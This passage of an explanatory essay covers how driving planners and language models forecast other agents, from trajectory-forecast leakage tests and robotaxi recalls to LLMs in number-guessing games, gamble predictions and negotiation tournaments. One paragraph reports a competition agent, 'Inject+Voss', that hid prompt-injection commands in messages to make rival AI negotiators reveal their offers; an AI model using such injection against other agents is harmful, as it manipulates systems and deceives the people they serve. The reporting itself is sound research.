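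In this form of control error, the planner overestimates its own influence. The error grows as plans get bolder, because a larger share of the recorded drivers who made bolder moves did so only after someone had given way. The example uses simple simulated drivers and a robot that accelerates very hard, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen on a real road. In its account, Google did not explain how its 2016 software made its forecast. But the bus driver could not have known the car's plan until it moved, which is the situation that a conditional forecast gets wrong.

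### Why accuracy on recorded traffic misleads

Testing a forecast against recorded traffic does not catch this problem, because the test favours the wrong model. Every driver in the recordings was reacting to the others, so the outcomes follow the conditional distribution, and a model that learns this distribution will predict them more accurately.

In the turning example, the interventional forecast of 70% is right for the robot, but when drivers in the recordings went, the oncoming car gave way 95% of the time. A common way to score a probability forecast is to take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower is better. Over those 40 turns, the conditional forecast scores 0.20 on average and the interventional forecast 0.40. A researcher who chose by this score would pick the conditional forecast, and the robot would then get into six times as many conflicts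 as that forecast predicts.

More recordings of the same kind would not help, since they would contain the same careful drivers. Letting the robot carry out its plans would show how people respond, but Tang and colleagues consider such real-world experiments expensive and dangerous, so they looked for a test that needs only recordings.

Their test checks whether knowing the robot's position in five seconds improves a forecast of where another car will be in one second. It should not, because nobody can react to a move that has not happened yet. If it does, the model is inferring the other car's earlier position from the robot's later one.

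To measure this, they used *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for sharing out credit among several contributors. They split the robot's six-second path into three two-second segments and asked how much each one improved the forecast of the other car's first two seconds. A segment's credit is the improvement it brings, averaged over the combinations of other segments that the model might already have. Writing v for the model's performance with a given set of segments, the credit for the second segment is

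⅓[v(2) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(1, 2) − v(1)] + ⅙[v(2, 3) − v(3)] + ⅓[v(1, 2, 3) − v(1, 3)]

When a segment is missing from the set, the researchers replace it with guesses from a second model that was not given the robot's real path. If the forecast follows the order of events, the second and third segments should score close to zero.

The researchers tried this on Trajectron++, a well-known forecasting model, using nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving. Trajectron++ receives the robot's future path through three channels. The first supplies the path step by step, which is harmless. The second operates only during training. The third compresses the whole path into a summary that the model uses from the first moment of its forecast, so the end of the path can affect the beginning of the forecast. The researchers compared the original model with a version in which they blocked the third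 channel.

| How they measured the forecast | Version | Credit for 0–2 s | Credit for 2–4 s | Credit for 4–6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in position | Original | 0.0148 | 0.0049 | 0.0044 |
| | Blocked | 0.0053 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Error in final position | Original | 0.0332 | 0.0117 | 0.0109 |
| | Blocked | 0.0156 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Probability given to the actual path | Original | 0.0636 | 0.0192 | 0.0179 |
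| | Blocked | 0.0119 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |

In the original model, the two later segments received 37% to 41% of the total credit, depending on the measure, so more than a third of the benefit of knowing the robot's plan came from moves the other driver could not yet have seen. Blocking the channel removed nearly all of this benefit. The amounts are small and vary widely from scene to scene, as one would expect if most recorded cars have little effect on each other.

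An ordinary accuracy comparison could easily have favoured the original. Both versions reduced average position error by 6.94% compared with a model that had no access to the robot's plan. The original improved by 13.4% on the probability given to the actual path, and the blocked version by only 4.84%. Tang and colleagues propose that benchmarks should exclude any model whose later segments receive more than some small amount of credit before comparing accuracy.

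The check uses two-second blocks, so it can miss a model that uses the robot's position at 1.8 seconds to forecast the other car at half a second. It may also miss the traffic-light mistake, because a car that brakes just after its neighbour looks the same in the recordings whether it is reacting to the neighbour or to the light. And a model whose forecasts depend only on earlier events can still be wrong about how people respond to a plan unlike anything in its training data. Tang and colleagues recommend a separate detector for such plans, to stop the planner from exploiting a forecast where it is least reliable.

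### Planners that let others react step by step

Tang and colleagues also suggested modelling every vehicle together and then holding the robot's moves fixed. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* describes a 2025 version of this approach. The researchers train a model to imitate human drivers and put it in control of every vehicle in a simulated scene. They then change one vehicle's action and run the scene again to see what would follow. The other vehicles can respond only to what has happened so far in the simulation.

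INTERACT, the September 2026 planner by Distelzweig and colleagues, does something similar while the car is driving. It generates five candidate paths for the next four seconds, such as changing lanes early, changing lanes late, or staying in lane. For each candidate, a forecasting model simulates all the vehicles half a second at a time. After each step, the planner replaces the model's prediction for the self-driving car with the move in the candidate path. The model then predicts the other vehicles' next moves without using the part of the path still to come.

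Distelzweig and colleagues call this procedure exact conditioning. In Tang and colleagues' terms it is an intervention, because it gives no extra weight to futures in which a human driver would have chosen the same path. The difference in wording is confusing but harmless here. The procedure leaves out the factor that made the collisions disappear at the crossing.

INTERACT then adjusts each candidate path to make it faster, smoother and safer. Repeating the forecast after every adjustment would take too long, so it keeps the original forecast, on the assumption that people react to the general intention behind a manoeuvre and not to its exact details. To keep that assumption reasonable, the planner lowers a path's score as it moves away from the path used for the forecast.

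When the researchers removed this penalty, the car's progress score rose by 4.0 points on a set of difficult simulated scenarios, but its score for keeping a safe time margin before a possible collision fell by 6.3. On a set of 30 lane changes, the safety score fell by 6.7, equivalent to two of the 30. The planner had made what Distelzweig and colleagues call overconfident adjustments, finding paths that looked good only because the other vehicles were still reacting to a different path. A penalty five times the usual size made the car slower but no safer.

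They also measured the effect of the opposite error. In the lane changes, replacing the reactive forecast with a passive one made the car more timid, lowering progress by 6.1 points without changing the safety scores. On the difficult scenarios, the passive forecast did just as well overall. Most driving does not depend on how others react, so a planner usually gains little from modelling their reactions. All these results come from simulated traffic, so they depend on how realistically the simulated drivers respond.

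Some other current planners still make the same kind of mistake as the coupled planner in the cooking game. Distelzweig and colleagues criticise a family of methods that compute the car's path and everyone else's in a single step, because these methods assume that all the vehicles share one objective. Each driver has their own objective, and may not care whether the self-driving car gets to its exit.

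A driving network can also contain a forecast that engineers cannot read directly. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines three networks by training simple readouts on their internal activity, one for the expected movement of other vehicles and one for the network's own plan. When the researchers altered the internal forecast, the plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for one network, 37 of 58 for another and 40 of 64 for the third. Correcting a mistaken forecast often led to a more suitable plan. A wrong expectation about another driver can therefore cause a wrong manoeuvre in these networks, although the plan stayed the same in more than a third of the cases.

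### What robotaxi recalls attribute to bad forecasts

Most of the recent robotaxi recalls were unrelated to misjudging another driver. *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (Insurance Journal, 2026) lists others over flooded roads and pole-like objects. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports the latest two, which cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles and concern closed motorway lanes and police hand signals. An earlier Waymo recall did involve a wrong prediction about another vehicle, but that vehicle was being towed and made no choices of its own.

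Zoox, however, attributed a 2025 crash to a wrong prediction about another driver. On 8 April, an empty robotaxi belonging to the Amazon-owned company collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered right, expecting the other car to move forward, but the other car had stopped to let it pass. Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles and explained the fault to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). If a car edged out of a driveway and then stopped, a robotaxi travelling above 40 mph could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep coming, plan its path around that prediction, and be unable to respond in time.

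The Google car had expected a bus to yield, but the bus kept going. The Zoox car made the opposite mistake in Las Vegas when it expected a driver to keep going and the driver yielded. Google's remedy was to lower the estimated chance that others will yield, which would have made the Zoox car's forecast worse. In its own description, Zoox emphasized how confident the car's forecast was, and the fault resembles that of the cooking-game planner that gave all the probability to one reply. A driver edging out of a driveway may go or stop, so a car traveling at 40 mph needs a path that is safe in either case.

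Waymo reported a different kind of misreading in December 2025, when it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. Its cars had stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, as the law requires, but then driven on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars were designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo changed how it predicted other road users' intentions, and the software then sometimes determined that the car was in the school bus's way and should move.

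The software had inferred that the bus driver wanted to get going, when the bus was signalling everyone to stay stopped. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of a vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. The fix therefore doesn't rely only on better forecasts, and a mistaken guess about the driver's intentions should matter less.

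The remedy may not have been enough. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether it had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). At least one of the later incidents had another cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

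## A number-guessing game in which models expect people to reason too well

The planners in the cooking game and on the road had to predict what one other person would do in the next few seconds. Economists have long tested the same skill with a simpler game. Several players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Unless they get lucky, players can win only by predicting the others' choices well.

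Perfect reasoning leads to 0. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and it makes no sense to guess higher. If all the players see this, the target cannot exceed 44.4, and if they all see that too, it cannot exceed 29.6. The argument continues down to 0. If everyone chooses 0, nobody gains by switching, so everyone choosing 0 is a *Nash equilibrium*.

Real people stop reasoning much earlier. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reviews three decades of results, beginning with Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments. Nagel's students chose 36.7 on average. Across this game and a version where the target was half the average, nobody chose 0 and only 6% chose a number below 10.

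### Thinking a few steps ahead

*Level-k* theory explains such guesses by supposing that people reason for only a few steps. A level-0 player ignores the others and picks at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In general, a level-k player guesses

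50 × (2/3)ᵏ

Each player in this theory has an oddly narrow view of the others. A level-3 player, for instance, believes that everyone else thinks exactly two steps ahead and that nobody picks at random. *Cognitive hierarchy* theory drops this assumption and has each player face a mix of all the lower levels. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CHBench*, describe the usual version, in which the share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution:

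f(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

The single parameter, λ, is the average level in the population. A player at level k knows the relative sizes of the groups at lower levels but overlooks anyone at level k or higher.

With λ = 1, levels 0 and 1 are equally common. A level-2 player therefore expects half the others to average 50 and half to choose 33.3. The expected average is 41.7, so the player guesses two thirds of that, or 27.8. A level-3 player expects 40% of the others to be level 0, 40% level 1 and 20% level 2. The expected average is 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 33.3 + 0.2 × 27.8 = 38.9, so the guess is 25.9.

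| Level | Share of players when λ = 1 | Guess in level-k theory | Guess in cognitive hierarchy theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 50 (average) | 50 (average) |
| 1 | 37% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 18% | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| 3 | 6% | 14.8 | 25.9 |
| 4 | 2% | 9.9 | 25.4 |

The average guess in the cognitive hierarchy population is 37.8, close to that of Nagel's students, and the target is 25.2. Deeper thinkers guess closer to this target because they have a more complete picture of the other players. In level-k theory, deeper thinkers' guesses fall below the target and approach 0 because these players don't account for most people reasoning less deeply.

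Language models do not always reason deeply in games. Liu, Du and colleagues fitted both theories to the choices of six models in fifteen small two-player games, and the models' average levels ranged from about 0.4 to 1.3.

### When a lower guess loses

If the average is 37, the target is about 24.7, so a guess of 22 misses by 2.7 and a guess of 18 misses by 6.7. The player who chose 18 expected an average of 27 and lost by overestimating how far the others would reason. The two players' own guesses lower the average a little, but not enough to matter in a large group. If 16 people average 37 and two more players choose 18 and 22, the target is 23.4 and 22 still beats 18.

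In the competitive game from Carroll and colleagues' paper, a planner that prepared for a perfect opponent could never do worse than it expected. A number game with many players offers no such protection. A player who expects perfect rivals chooses 0, but if the other 17 players average 37, the target is 23.3, and anyone who chose a number from 1 to 46 is closer.

With only two players, choosing 0 is completely safe. The target is always below the midpoint between the two numbers, so the lower number is closer to it. A player who sees this doesn't need to predict the opponent's choice.

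### Five models against sixteen kinds of group

Alekseenko and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta on the game. They used sixteen scenarios that copied earlier experiments with people, and asked each model for a number and an explanation 50 times per scenario. The prompt described the opponents, for instance as undergraduates, the audience of an academic conference, or people experiencing anger.

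The researchers compared the models' guesses with the people's average guesses. But a player who wants to win should guess lower than the average person, so the target is a better standard. Four scenarios had 18 players and a known human average:

| Opponents | Target | People's average | Winning target | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
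| Undergraduates | 1/2 of average | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Undergraduates | 2/3 of average | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year students | 2/3 of average | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Conference audience | 2/3 of average | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

The models guessed lower than people in 18 of the 20 comparisons, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models' play is more sophisticated. But the models' guesses were below the winning target in 11 cases and above it in nine. In Nagel's original two-thirds game, all five models guessed too low, as one would expect if they overestimated students' reasoning. Llama guessed too low in every game, but the two GPT models guessed too high in three of the four.

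The guesses are harder to interpret because the prompt described each model as belonging to the same group as its opponents, with the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. A model might have been trying to answer like a typical student instead of trying to beat one. The prompt also didn't mention a prize, although the people in the original experiments had played for one.

The models adjusted to their opponents, but not always by the right amount. The researchers checked six pairs of scenarios in which the guess should be lower in one than in the other. Five pairs differed in the opponents and one in the size of the fraction. Every model guessed lower where it should have in all six. The winning target is about 7 points lower against the conference audience than against the first-year students, but Gemini lowered its guess by 16 points, Llama by 15, and GPT-4o mini by only 2. Gemini also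 averaged 24.9 against people who had scored low on a short test of careful thinking and 0.4 against people who had scored high, apparently treating the high scorers as almost perfect reasoners.

In the two-player games, 0 cannot lose whatever the other player does, but the models still tried to forecast the opponent's guess. Their average guesses ranged from 18.7 to 26.0 against a first-year student and were lower against someone from a conference audience. None of their explanations included the fact that 0 is safe. People often miss this too. In an earlier experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of conference-goers chose 0 in the two-player game.

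Small changes in wording sometimes changed the models' answers considerably. When the researchers replaced words in the prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average in Nagel's two-thirds game rose from 22.2 to 33.5 and Gemini's fell from 14.9 to 7.5. When they recast the game as a television show with stones in a pot, Llama answered 0 every time in ten of the sixteen scenarios. The models mostly still adjusted their answers in the same direction after these changes, but a single average is weak evidence of what a model believes about people.

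### Newer models

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play the two-thirds game, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model played 50 games against humans, 50 against other AI models and 50 against "AI models like you". Seven models, mostly older or smaller ones, made no sensible distinction between these opponents. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically answered 50 whoever the opponents were, and Claude 3 Haiku answered 33.

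The other 21 all guessed lower against AI models than against people, typically 0 instead of 20. Kim calls this self-awareness, but a simpler explanation is that the models had learned to expect different things from people and machines. Twenty is a good guess against people, a little low for Nagel's students and almost exactly right for the first-year students in the table above. Zero is a riskier guess against AI models, because some models in the same experiment answered 33 or 50.

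*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models against recorded games between real people on MobLab, an online platform for economics experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did best, winning 17% of their sessions. Claude Opus 5 won 16%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 12%, GPT-5.6 Sol 10% and GPT-5.4 8%. The average player wins about 17% of the time in a group of six and about 6% in a group of 18, so how good a 17% win rate is depends on the number of players.

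The differences between models are easier to interpret. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before it answers, won about twice as often as the newer GPT-5.4, which does. Too much reasoning could explain this, but we can't tell from win rates whether the losing guesses were too low or too high. Claude Opus 5's high score also suggests that a recent, capable model can do well at this game.

### Do models revise their expectations?

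*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) argues that language models that misjudge the other players in one round do not learn from the result and do better in the next. Teo, an independent researcher, tested one family of open models, Qwen 2.5, in 360 settings that combined six model sizes, five degrees of randomness, two levels of numerical precision, three ways of framing the game, and versions of each model with and without training to follow instructions.

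In the single-round number game that Teo's models played, each model kept to one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses are spread out. Larger models mostly guessed lower, but the largest answered 44.4 almost every time, which is the result of two steps of reasoning starting from 100 instead of 50.

The evidence about learning comes from a different game. Four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so each token contributed gains the group 0.6 tokens overall but loses the contributor 0.6. People usually start by contributing about half their tokens and then gradually give less. In the data Teo used, their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. Models of every size kept their contributions level or raised them slightly.

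Teo also told the models which round was the last. A selfish player has no reason to contribute in that round, because nobody can respond afterwards, and people usually cut their contributions somewhat. The largest Qwen model still gave its usual amount at four of the five degrees of randomness. But when Teo told it what the others would give on average, it raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from them, much as cooperative people do.

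Teo concludes that a model retrieves a level of reasoning suited to the type of game and keeps to it. The coupled planner in the cooking game had a similar fault. The evidence for Teo's conclusion is weaker than the 360 settings suggest, because all four players in a group were copies of the same model. If they all start by giving about the same amount, the others' choices give none of them a reason to change. The last-round test avoids this problem, but a model that keeps contributing may have learned to be generous.

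The models are also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the paper is a working draft. Stronger models behave differently at the end of a game. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found that cooperation collapsed in the last round when the game had a fixed end.

### Predicting which gamble people will take

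In a number-guessing game, players forecast what other people will do while also trying to win. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tests the forecast alone, using a large collection of choices between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $12 or nothing. The second gamble has the higher *expected value*, because 0.5 × $12 is $6, but many people prefer the certain $5. The researchers took 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people, and asked five models what a person would choose.

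They then measured how closely the forecasts correlated with people's real choices and with a simple rule of always taking the option with the higher expected value. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Who chose or predicted | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0.48 | 0.28 |
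| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, answering at once | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning first | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Claude 3 Opus, reasoning first | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 70B, reasoning first | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning first | 0.46 | 0.57 |

When the GPT models reasoned step by step, they mostly worked out which gamble was better and predicted that people would take it. When GPT-4o was asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to those people had made.

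Reasoning did improve the correlation with people's choices, but it also made the forecasts all-or-nothing, because a model that reasoned first gave the same answer each time. If 60% of people take the second gamble, a forecast that everyone will take it gets the majority choice right but is wrong about four people in ten. GPT-4 Turbo's average squared error rose from 0.137 to 0.160 when it reasoned first, even though its correlation improved.

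The researchers also tested the models on the reverse task, inferring what people like from what they choose. In an earlier psychology experiment, participants had ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular sweet. Their rankings correlated at 0.98 with the rankings predicted by a theory that assumes people choose rationally. GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.97 with the participants'. People therefore interpret one another as more rational than they are, and so do the models.

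This may be why an over-rational forecast sounds plausible to people who check it. It does not show that people would have predicted the gambles as badly as the models did, because Liu and colleagues did not collect human forecasts of the same choices. They cite earlier work in which people expected others to be less swayed by risk than they were themselves.

Those models date from 2024. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the underlying tendency persists in models that reason before answering, though both examined the models' own choices, not their forecasts of other people's. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with human participants. Reasoning models tended to choose rationally, and framing a problem in terms of gains or losses had little effect on their choices. Conversational models were less rational and slightly more like people. Comparisons between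 open models suggested that training in mathematics was a key cause of the difference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering maximize expected gains unless instructed otherwise. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's own choices and its forecasts of people's choices were almost equally rational, so how a model chooses may well carry over to how it expects others to choose.

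### Rational is not the same as obedient

Expecting people to reason well is different from expecting them to do what the planner wants, and in the number game the two are nearly opposites. A player who reasons down to 0 expects strong rivals, while a planner using the joint calculation from the concert example would expect its rivals to choose whatever numbers let it win. The difference is even clearer with the gambles, because the model gained nothing from either choice. Wishful thinking therefore cannot explain why it still predicted that people would choose more rationally than they did.

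Whether a planner expects its partner to be rational or obedient, it replaces the partner's decision with its own calculation. It works out what the partner should do, for the partner's benefit if it expects rationality and for its own if it expects obedience, and then assumes the partner will do it. When the two share a score, as the cooks in *Overcooked* do, the best move for one is also the best move for the other. Someone watching the coupled planner therefore could not tell which kind of partner it expected.

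Some overestimates of this kind are ordinary bad forecasts, such as choosing 18 because the others seemed likely to average 27. Choosing 0 because rational people must all choose 0 is much closer to a control error, since the player's theory allows only one answer. The models differed widely in how often they reasoned this way. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' explanations, and 487 of Llama's 800 followed the argument all the way to 0 or cited the equilibrium, compared with 16 of Claude's 800.

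The concert organiser can make the same mistake. Suppose the organiser calculates that the hall's owner would be slightly better off agreeing. If the owner is perfectly rational, and the organiser's calculation is right, the owner is certain to agree and plan A is worth 10. Psychologists often use a gentler formula, which Liu and colleagues describe, in which better options are only more likely:

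P(yes) = e^U(yes) / (e^U(yes) + e^U(no))

U(yes) and U(no) stand for how much the owner values each answer. If U(yes) is 0.5 higher than U(no), the owner agrees with probability 0.62. That is just below the 0.64 that plan A needs, so the organiser should choose the garden, even though the owner will probably say yes. The formula allows for refusal, but the values in it are still the organiser's estimates.

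### Training on what people actually chose

One possible remedy is to train models on records of human decisions. Some evidence suggests that ordinary training moves models away from how people actually decide. A language model first learns to continue text, and its developer then usually trains it further to give answers that people approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of open models before and after this further training. They checked the probabilities that each model gave to a person's possible choices against 10,050 real decisions in games that lasted several rounds.

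The models without the further training predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Shapira and colleagues suggest that approved answers are fair and cooperative, whereas people in long games also bluff and retaliate. The further-trained models did better in the opening round, before anyone had a history to react to. They also predicted people better in 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once and in 62 of 90 on choices between gambles.

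The last result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that models expect people to be too rational about gambles, because a model can make that error and still predict people better than its less trained version does. Shapira and colleagues also took each forecast directly, without letting the model reason first, whereas in Liu and colleagues' experiment reasoning brought the forecasts very close to expected value. The games with several rounds matter more for a planner, because its partner may already have refused once or felt cheated.

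Several research groups have trained models directly on human behaviour. Huang and colleagues tested three families of these models, including Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments. The leading general models were better at predicting individuals, but their forecasts understated how much answers vary across a population. They reproduced between 53% and 70% of the standard deviation of people's answers, while Centaur reproduced 93%.

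Too little variation is a serious fault when a plan depends on a yes or a no, because it can turn a likely yes into a certain one, as one version of FF-Replan did. Teo found that mixing models with different settings recovered much of the missing spread. The relative spread was 0.109 for a single setting, 0.179 for the mixture and 0.200 for people.

Huang and colleagues then trained two open models on about 649,000 examples from economic games, personality surveys and research papers. This improved predictions of the spread by 46% to 63%, but predictions for individuals by only 4% to 12%. A model can learn how often owners refuse from records of what other people chose, but those records help much less in predicting whether this owner will.

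Centaur won only 4% of its number games, fewer than any of the general models. We shouldn't expect a good imitation of a person to win, since it will choose something like 37 when the target is 25. To play well, a planner would use the imitation to forecast the other players' choices and then calculate its own best response. The human-aware agent in the cooking game learned in roughly this way.

### What people expect of models

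People can also misjudge how models will play. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the two-thirds game in groups of three for a £3 prize. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against the models. The share who chose 0 was 4.2% against other students and 15.3% against the models.

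Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models would be able to reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. This second belief resembles a joint plan, because it relies on two other players choosing the student's number without communicating. Students played all the games against people first, so practice may explain part of the drop in the average guess. In the three sessions where students had already played other versions of the game, the drop was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

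Both chatbots, the early versions ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, had chosen 50, so neither reached level 1. The students who chose 0 had badly misjudged them but still won, because guesses of 0, 50 and 50 give a target of 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. In a group of five or more, with everyone else on 50, a guess of 0 would have lost.

People do not always treat models as a special kind of opponent. In the game *Colonel Blotto*, players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. *Not Yet* (2026) describes tournaments of this game in which people competed first against one another, then against a field that included some strategies written by language models, and finally against equal numbers of human and model strategies. People outperformed the models and showed little sign of changing their strategies as the field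 changed. They may have been thinking more about the rules than about their opponents.

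## Negotiating agents and the other side's freedom to say no

Unlike the number-guessing game, a negotiation requires agreement, so either side can prevent a deal by refusing. A negotiator therefore has to estimate separately what the other side wants, what it will accept, and what it will do after a refusal. For example, a seller may want a high price but accept a low one on a slow day. If a buyer refuses the seller's price, the seller may lower it, wait, or sell to somebody else.

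### What an offer is worth

The worst deal that a party would accept is its *reservation price*. Suppose the concert organiser needs to hire a piano for one evening. A shop charges £500, so the organiser will pay anyone else £500 at most. A neighbour has an equally good piano and would hire it out for some minimum between £200 and £400. The organiser doesn't know the figure and considers every amount in that range equally likely. The neighbour then accepts an offer of £x with probability (x − 200)/200, and the organiser saves 500 − x compared with the shop:

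expected saving = (500 − x) × (x − 200)/200

| Offer | Chance of a yes | Saving if the neighbour agrees | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | 0% | £300 | £0 |
| £250 | 25% | £250 | £62.50 |
| £300 | 50% | £200 | £100 |
| £350 | 75% | £150 | £112.50 |
| £400 | 100% | £100 | £100 |

An organiser who takes the neighbour's agreement for granted looks only at the third column and offers £200, which the neighbour will almost certainly refuse. The best single offer is £350. The neighbour still refuses that offer one time in four, so a refusal doesn't prove that the organiser made a mistake.

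The calculation changes if the organiser can make a second offer. A neighbour who turns down £300 must have a minimum between £300 and £400, so the best second offer is £400. Starting at £300 gains the organiser an average of £100 from the first offer and half of £100 from the second, or £150 in total. But the neighbour may promise the piano to someone else before the second offer. If the chance that it is still available is less than one half, the organiser does better to start at £350. A neighbour who expects a second offer may also refuse £300 just to get the higher one.

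A poor result can have several causes. The organiser may misjudge the neighbour, for example by thinking that £250 will probably be enough. The organiser may know that the neighbour worries about scratches, and promise professional movers without asking for a lower price in return. Or the organiser may bargain badly, get the sums wrong and agree to pay £550. Of these mistakes, only misjudging the neighbour can be a control error, and only if the organiser treats the neighbour's agreement as settled.

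### Friendly agents and tough ones

The largest of the experiments was a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, had the agents negotiate with one another about 120,000 times, with either side free to walk away. Every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions. Some negotiations were only over the price of a chair. Others were over the terms of a tenancy or a job offer, where both sides could gain by giving way on one issue in return for another.

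The researchers used another model, GPT-4.5, to score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Cold agents more often failed to reach a deal and ended up with nothing. Warm agents earned more points overall in the tenancy and job negotiations. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points. Dominant agents earned more, but the two sides together gained less. Dominance did not significantly change how often agents reached a deal.

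In the piano example, an offer of £250 looks better than £300 or £350 if we count only agreed deals, because it saves the most when the neighbour accepts. It is the worst of the three once we also count refusals. Judging negotiators only by their agreed deals therefore tends to favour those that take too little account of refusal.

The agent with the best overall results prepared before it negotiated, following instructions to work out its goals, its walk-away price, and what the other side probably cared about. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, among the highest rates in the competition. It ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it won for itself and in the 97th for the impression it left on the other agent.

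The agent that won the most value for itself, "Inject+Voss", avoided having to estimate what others would accept. It used *prompt injection*, which means hiding commands in a message so that another AI system follows them. The commands made other agents reveal what they might offer. If an agent then proposed anything worse, Inject+Voss replied "how am I supposed to do that?", a line from a popular negotiation method. Its opponents rated negotiating with it among the worst experiences in the competition.

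We can't tell from these results why the cold agents lost deals, because Vaccaro and colleagues did not measure what the agents expected of each other. A cold agent may have misjudged what others would accept, or its manner may have led them to refuse offers they would have taken from a friendlier agent. It is also possible that people who wrote warm instructions wrote better ones in other respects.

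### Knowing what the other side wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) at the business software company Salesforce looked more closely at what agents know about each other. They had two agents negotiate ten terms of a car deal, including the price, model, delivery date and warranty. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers gave each agent its own randomly chosen priorities. In some negotiations they also gave one or both agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with advice on how to use it as leverage.

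The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement and scored the results on a scale where 0 is no better for a side than walking away and 1 is the best possible deal for that side.

| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

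When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose and the seller's fell. The researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 and saw the same pattern, though the seller's loss was small.

The results may be worse than these averages suggest, because the averages may leave out failed negotiations, as those in the paper's second experiment do. If they do, and we count each failure as 0, the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 when the seller gets the list, and the buyer's falls from 0.57 to 0.56, so the information would have helped neither side. The researchers set the value of walking away equal to that of the worst contract each side was allowed to sign, so neither side could do better by refusing a permitted contract.

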